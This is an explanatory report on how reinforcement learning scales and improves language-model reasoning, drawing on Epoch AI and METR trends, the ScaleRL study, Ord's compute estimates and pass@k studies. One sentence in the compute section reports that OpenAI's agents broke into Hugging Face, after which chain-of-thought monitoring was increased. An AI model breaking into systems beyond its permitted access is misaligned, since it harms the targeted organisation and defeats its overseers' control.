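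The scores of conventional models support the earlier date. The best score rose only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then 6.7 points in the six months to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Epoch AI separates reasoning from non-reasoning models using a cut-off date and a short list of exceptions, without knowing how much RL each received, so some of the "non-reasoning" models may have owed part of their improvement to RL.

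DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide a cleaner comparison because they share a documented base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a difference of about a year's progress at the non-reasoning pace. This difference does not isolate the effect of RL, because R1's training also included imitation. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit.

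Since o1, the index has risen at a roughly steady rate. The trend for reasoning models implies a score of about 165 for early September 2026, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, a score of 167. Through that date, the index shows no sign that gains from reasoning models were shrinking. But it doesn't adjust for spending, so it can't show whether each point was becoming more expensive.

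The "90% faster" figure also depends on how Epoch AI constructed the ECI. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It estimates how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people need, and a model may finish the task much faster.

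METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown about 3.6x a year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days, which means growth of about 17x a year. These periods overlap, so the 196-day figure includes the faster recent years.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range in 2024, when the trend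 seemed to speed up.

This can't explain the fast growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A year later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even at the lower limit of 5 hours, the doubling time over that year would be about 150 days.

The interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 89 days with the new one.

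Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR's tasks also favour models trained on problems with checkable answers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them and none involves working with anyone else. In November 2026 METR released a larger set with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker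 on tasks that required judgement. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful.

### Newer attempts to separate the causes

Epoch AI's April 2026 report confirms that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models but doesn't divide it among possible causes. Heavier use of RL, more compute used to produce answers, and writing out a chain of thought all arrived within a few months, so a trend in public scores can't show how much each contributed.

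Testing a reasoning model without its chain of thought removes one of these factors. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer immediately. The estimate is rough because the model solved almost everything in the test set, and the wider range is 8 minutes to an hour. In a forecast based on data up to April 2026, time horizons without chain of thought exceeded 7 minutes only by 2028.

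Recent models have therefore become much better even when they don't write out their reasoning, so longer thinking can't account for all the progress since o1. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL, since pretraining and imitation can also improve immediate answers. Its tasks also differ from METR's, so dividing one horizon by the other wouldn't measure the value of thinking.

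The use of AI in AI research may have become another important cause of progress in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

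This qualifies the picture of steady progress since o1. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models more capable than any released to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers it defensible to say that, judging by public models alone, the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. If it is even roughly right, some of the recent gains that look like returns to RL came from AI tools that sped up all kinds of research.

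### What comparisons of closed models cannot show

A company may change the pretraining data, the examples the model learns to imitate and the RL tasks between one model and the next, so comparing the two models measures the combined effect. The comparison also can't show how the gain depends on the amount of RL, because companies rarely disclose that amount. Ord's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore don't predict what ten times as much RL would add, which he addresses in a separate argument.

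Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its long-run trends have no comparison group after early 2025 to show what pretraining alone would have achieved. Higher spending or better data could have sped up progress from pretraining alone too. If so, the gap between 14 and 6 points a year overstates what reasoning training contributed.

To separate the causes, a developer would have to give copies of one base model different amounts of RL and test each copy at several fixed answer lengths. Ord points out that the leading companies could easily do this, since they have the base models, which outsiders usually lack.

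## What happens when reinforcement learning is given more compute

Few researchers outside the largest companies can afford to test how a model improves as it receives more RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for what they call the first large-scale systematic study of this, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Their results help to show whether each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last, which bears on whether progress comes in steps.

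### The scaling study

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its score was the share of correct attempts. Runs that used more compute went through the same training problems again.

The researchers first changed one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid each choice in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see whether it still helped. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model.

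They describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, R(C) is the model's score at that point, and R₀ is its score at the start. A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, so with a higher B the model gets close to the ceiling sooner. The formula applies to one model and one set of training data.

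Suppose R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10. At C = 10 the denominator is 2, so the model has gained half of the available 0.4 and scores 0.40. Increasing C to 100 reduces the denominator to 1.1 and raises the score by 16 points to 0.56. Another tenfold increase, to C = 1,000, adds only about 3 points, bringing the score to 0.60. Doubling B would raise the score at C = 100 to 0.60, but more compute could not take it above that. Raising A to 0.7 instead would give 0.65 at C = 100, and more compute could bring the score close to 0.70.

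### What raises the ceiling

ScaleRL had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, higher than recipes modelled on published ones from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so relying on short runs can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. The table shows the effects of the main choices.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
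| Longer answers (about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| CISPO instead of DAPO as the training objective | Higher ceiling at first; within ScaleRL, mainly faster |
| 32-bit numbers in the final layer | Ceiling of 0.61 instead of 0.52 at first; little effect within ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model |
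| Dropping problems the model has mastered | Higher ceiling at first; within ScaleRL, mainly faster |
| Generating answers continuously during updates | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
| Number of attempts per problem, with the total fixed | Little effect |

A technical detail such as numerical precision can matter a great deal. One group of GPUs generates answers while another updates the model, and their software gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch distorts the ratio ρ in GRPO and similar methods. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer reduces the error.

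DAPO and CISPO use the same ratio differently. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, can stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it.

The line between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect efficiency is less clear than the study's summary makes it seem. Khatri and colleagues say the selection of training problems mainly affects efficiency, but in their first tests, the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, undoing a single choice usually left the ceiling about the same and mainly slowed the run. Ceilings fitted to three repeats of the same recipe varied by about ±0.02, so differences that small between recipes could be due to chance.

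A plateau in one run doesn't show that RL in general has stopped working, because the ceiling depends on the model and training setup. The researchers also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who approaches a ceiling can therefore start again from a stronger base model.

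Early training predicted later results well. The researchers fitted a curve to the smaller model's scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and later scores followed that curve up to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. These tests extend the curve to two or three times the compute used for the fit, but a company planning its next models may want to know the effect of ten or a hundred times as much RL.

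The test problems also came from the same set as the training problems, so the main score may not reflect performance on other kinds of problems. Scores on AIME 2024 rose along with the main score, but in runs with few problems per step, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the main score was still improving.

### An S-curve or a straight line

Several papers from 2026 use a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

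R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that amount, and B_lin is the slope. Meta reported gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws and points out that most runs end long before an S-curve would flatten.

The laws are almost impossible to tell apart over a short range of compute. In the worked example above, a straight line that touches the S-curve at C = 10 predicts a score of 0.469 at C = 20, and the S-curve predicts 0.467. At C = 100 the line predicts 0.63 and the S-curve 0.56, and at C = 1,000 they predict 0.86 and 0.60. The line would pass 1.0, or 100%, at about C = 4,000, so a straight-line law can't hold indefinitely for any score with a maximum.

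Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on maths alone and one on maths with some programming. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps very closely. Their predictions for the later steps were reliable for maths and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

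Neither law fit best in every case. The model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line. The other model began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its overall average and its scores on two maths benchmarks and a planning benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a simplified mathematical model in which RL changes how often an AI model chooses each reasoning strategy. In that derivation, both laws are approximations that hold over a limited range of compute.

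A good fit to either law is therefore weak evidence about what happens at ten times the compute. The published experiments support forecasts for a two- or threefold increase in compute, mostly in maths, but don't show whether the next tenfold increase will improve performance as much as the last. The two studies also used public training data and models far smaller than the leading ones, and they included no long tasks involving tools.

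### Ord's comparison with test-time compute

Even if each tenfold increase in RL compute continues to bring the same gain, the next one could be too expensive. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the effect of 100 times as much test-time compute.

His main evidence is the pair of curves OpenAI published with o1. On the test-time curve, 100x more compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. On the RL curve, 100x more compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute thus added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, so matching the gain from 100x more test-time compute would take about 10,000x more RL compute. By the same rule, 10x more RL compute gives about the same gain as 3x more test-time compute.

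OpenAI withheld the amounts of compute, but the comparison needs only the slopes of the curves. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's expanded version from November 2025, reproduces a later copy of the chart with the relative scale marked. This scale confirms that both curves cover about a 100-fold increase in compute.

A longer RL curve, from a chart published at the launch of o3, shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000x, with the last tenfold increase coming from o3. In a separate comparison, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, as the rule predicts for a model with 10x the RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, one in programming and one in science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute,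 so this comparison can't test the rule.

The 10,000x figure is rounded up. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300x, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400x. At either figure, RL still appears to need a far larger increase in compute than test-time scaling does for the same gain. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of the gain on the RL curve came from test-time compute, and RL alone would need an even larger increase.

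#### Why the cost rises suddenly

RL could grow quickly at first because it began as a tiny part of training. Suppose a company spends 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, then increases RL tenfold. Total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. If the new model needs a third as many tokens for the same work, the extra compute is well worth it.

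Increasing RL compute raises the total much faster once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. If each uses 1 unit, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimated in late 2025 that companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

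Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that using 1,000 times more test-time compute has about the same effect as using 100 times more training compute. By Ord's estimate, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, so it would need 1,000,000 times more compute. For xAI's Grok 4, which used 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would require five new data centres of the same size for each existing GPU, and five years of the world's electricity.

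This last estimate is much weaker than the 10,000x figure, which comes from the models in question. It relies on two sources for how training compute trades off against test-time compute. Both date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models, and one is a study of board games.

In his October essay, Ord expected a further 10x of RL to bring one more jump in reasoning ability, after which cheap growth would end. The November version allows for one or two jumps, from a further 10x or 100x. The difference matters because, under his rule, 10x more RL has the same effect as 3x more test-time compute, and 100x more RL has the same effect as 10x more.

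#### Replies to the argument

Ord measured the slope for RL on models from one company, OpenAI, and on one kind of maths exam. He reasons that other companies can't be getting much better results from RL, since their models are about as good. But models with different mixtures of pretraining and RL could perform similarly.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of Ord's analysis but argues that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The ScaleRL study supports this view, since changes in method made its runs faster and sometimes raised the performance ceiling without more compute. Ord's slope describes how much performance improved with more compute under OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025, and better methods could produce larger gains from the same compute.

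A stronger base model could do the same, as Scout's results suggest. Ord's calculation estimates what RL would achieve alone, but companies can improve pretraining and RL together. His data therefore don't fully support his conclusion that developers may lose the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. They do support the narrower conclusion that companies can't repeat the RL gains of 2024 and 2025, which came at almost no extra cost.

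Epoch AI also notes that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so long chains of thought may not stay expensive. Because training is a one-off cost, expensive RL can also be worthwhile even at Ord's exchange rate. Starting from equal amounts of RL and pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL costs an extra nine times the pretraining bill. If the extra RL cuts the tokens needed for the same work to a third, it saves two-thirds of the cost of serving users. The company therefore comes out ahead if serving users would otherwise have cost more than 13.5 times the pretraining bill. Only a widely used model would justify the expense, and the leading companies have such models.

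### When RL would catch up with the largest training runs

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. OpenAI had said it increased training compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which almost certainly referred to RL compute. The two models came out four months apart, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about 4x a year. Once RL compute caught up, its growth would have to slow to roughly that rate, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

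How much compute RL used at first is uncertain. Epoch AI put R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues, using DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, give a much lower share for R1-Zero, 3.75%. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Epoch's figure for R1. That gap is slightly more than two successive increases of the size from o1 to o3.

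DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that Epoch AI's estimate was too high. The estimate implied that R1's RL alone cost about $1 million, more than three times the $294,000 total that DeepSeek reported. If RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, starting from a fifth as much compute would delay the forecast by only two to four months.

The scale of a model's RL training is hard to infer from its performance. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both still had impressive scores, but their developers had first trained them to imitate chains of thought from other reasoning models. The companies that trained those earlier models had already done part of the work of discovering good reasoning.

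The first sign that RL had caught up came in July 2025, two months after the forecast. In a launch video, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. The chart came without a technical account of the training run.

OpenAI moved more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI prioritized post-training for GPT-5 because it offered better returns, but couldn't readily scale it up to GPT-4.5's compute at the time. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet spending quite as much on RL as on pretraining, but were probably close.

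SemiAnalysis' January 2026 industry analysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base model, though o3's base model is uncertain. If the claim is right, OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training and more RL compute. But SemiAnalysis also credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period.

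### Where the compute goes now

SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. They come from a chart in Lambert (2026), *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the slides of a November lecture. Lambert took the chart from the news site OfficeChai, not directly from SemiAnalysis.

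On these figures, post-training and RL went from about a thirteenth of pretraining compute to nearly eight times pretraining compute. Epoch AI's forecast that RL would catch up by about 2026 therefore looks right for how these two companies divide their compute, but it is harder to confirm for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs use only a small fraction of companies' research and development compute, with much of the rest going to experiments, so the 55% share may include many trial runs. The share also covers post-training other than RL, such as imitation.

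Pretraining's share of compute fell by a factor of 9.6, but if the two companies' total compute grew by more than that over the period, they used more compute for pretraining at the end than at the start.

The rise in share from 5% to 55% increased RL's compute elevenfold, on top of any growth in the total. The companies can't repeat that increase, because giving RL and other post-training every chip they have would only raise the share from 55% to 100%, a factor of about 1.8. Taking only the remaining pretraining compute would raise it to 62%, a factor of 1.13. RL compute can therefore grow much further only if total compute grows.

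If total compute grows 4x a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the largest training runs, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3 took about four months. This supports the second part of Epoch AI's forecast, that growth in RL compute would slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a steady rate up to September 2026, so it does not yet show the expected slowdown in capability gains. Better methods may have compensated for slower growth in RL compute, or the slowdown may come later, since the shift in compute was still under way in 2026.

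Total compute may grow faster at the companies that already have the most. In the podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discuss a shift in compute from serving users to training. They also expect Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years. The shift to training would use up the remaining factor of 1.8, while growth in the two companies' total compute could continue for longer.

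Some of the extra compute produces little additional learning. Lambert notes that leading companies use language models to grade tasks that a program can't check, and that longer attempts need more memory. OpenAI also began monitoring its models' chains of thought more heavily after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

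Attempts also take longer in software engineering than in maths or science. Microsoft AI measured a million attempts, or rollouts, from one day of a training run. The median maths or science attempt took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A longer attempt still yields only one pass-or-fail score, so moving from maths to software can use much more compute for the same amount of feedback. A single high-quality software task can also cost more than $10,000, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese press report on a SemiAnalysis discussion.

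## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, RL can train it to usually take the successful approach. This is an improvement because few users would ask the same question a hundred times and check every answer. But the model had already learned that approach in pretraining. If all of RL's gains are of this kind, pretraining limits them, and further progress needs another method to supply new approaches. If RL can also find approaches that the base model would almost never try, it depends much less on other methods.

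The condition has to be "almost never" rather than "never" because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Strictly speaking, RL can't produce anything that was impossible before. Researchers therefore ask whether the base model finds a solution in a realistic number of attempts, such as 256 or 1,024.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as with a group of k answers in GRPO.

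Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one and worse at the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the base model is nearly certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The RL-trained model never solves B, so its score can't rise above 50%, and the base model overtakes it at eight attempts. RL has tripled the score that developers usually report, but the model can no longer solve B.

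### Base models ahead at large k

DeepSeek noticed this pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of each. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six tests, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024.

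The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

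| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early losses at k = 256 are small, and they don't appear in every comparison. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The base model already solved 96.2% of those problems, so there was little room for a difference. One algorithm, Reinforce++, was also slightly ahead on the other two sets of problems.

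Results for individual problems fit the main finding better. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, four were solved only before RL training and one only after it.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems in school arithmetic and, excluding one ambiguous case, for five of six from AIME 2024. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

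As further evidence, the researchers measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Those answers were about as likely as the ones the base model tends to write. Two problems are a small sample, and the comparison can't show whether the same holds for problems the base model almost never solves.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns while current RL methods can't. But R1 had developed much of its reasoning through RL, starting from a far larger base model. The experiment shows that the small model could learn more than RL had taught it, but not whether R1's patterns came from pretraining or from RL.

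### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k overstates base models' ability. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if its chain of thought and answer are both right.

They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an attempt with flawed reasoning. In a large group of attempts, GRPO's average advantage is

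(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. RL therefore makes sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. The argument covers only the training problems, and it assumes that the model sometimes reasons soundly already. It can't show that RL creates reasoning the base model lacked.

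Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it, and had a small model distilled from R1 judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, which requires a correct chain of thought as well as a correct answer, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had none on Minerva.

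This conflicts with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the hand checks on AIME used a 7-billion-parameter model and Wen and colleagues tested one with 32 billion. The hand checks also covered only a few AIME problems, while Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge model that they acknowledge makes mistakes. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a few wrong verdicts can decide whether a problem counts as solved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by trying stricter and looser voting rules and checking some difficult cases by hand.

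In their own training run, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 steps. Such a quick gain is easier to explain if the model was switching to reasoning it could already do. Progress then slowed. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Longer and more varied training

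Another reply is that the RL runs in these studies were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for much longer. They suggested that earlier experiments, which often trained on a single subject, had stopped before the model could explore. Wen and colleagues report that the longer training produced new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. The gains were generally largest on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded.

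More training steps aren't enough by themselves, since pass@256 kept falling over the 450 steps in the table above. But that run used a set of 2,000 maths problems, and at 128 per step, the model went through them all about 29 times. By the end, it solved 42.5% of the training problems in one attempt but only 28.3% of new ones. It had probably become too specialised in its training set, which a larger and more varied set might have prevented.

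The order of the problems could matter too. Practice on easier problems may enable a model to occasionally solve a hard one, and RL can then reinforce those solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in this order can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. If so, tests of the base model would underestimate what RL could eventually achieve.

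### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Surprising evidence that RL brings out existing abilities comes from training with useless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
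| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the model can't have learned any from them. It must have become more likely to use a method it already knew. Shao and colleagues identify one such method, reasoning by writing Python code, even though the model couldn't run it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

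The increase from 65% to 90% accounts for only part of the gain. If both accuracy figures had stayed the same, it would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, so the model must also have become more accurate in other ways.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though the upward and downward pushes ought to cancel out. A revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping. If a token has a probability of 90% and the clipping limit is 20%, the upper limit is 108%, so it never stops an increase. The lower limit is 72%, which does stop decreases. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

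*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two competing explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models in general respond to random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains on models other than Qwen. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

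The base model's starting score is also in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat what the base model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Some of the reported gains may come from a prompt that made the base model look worse than it was.

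Useless rewards mostly stop helping outside the Qwen family and on newer problems. They did little for the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models, these weaker rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Another experiment suggests that the prompt can matter even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. Results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper proposes that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

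Many papers on RL for reasoning have tested their methods only on Qwen models. A gain on MATH-500 in such a paper is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the method also works on other models and on recent problems.

### Coverage can rise or fall

Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem before and after training. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so its baseline was a post-trained model rather than a base model.

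| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
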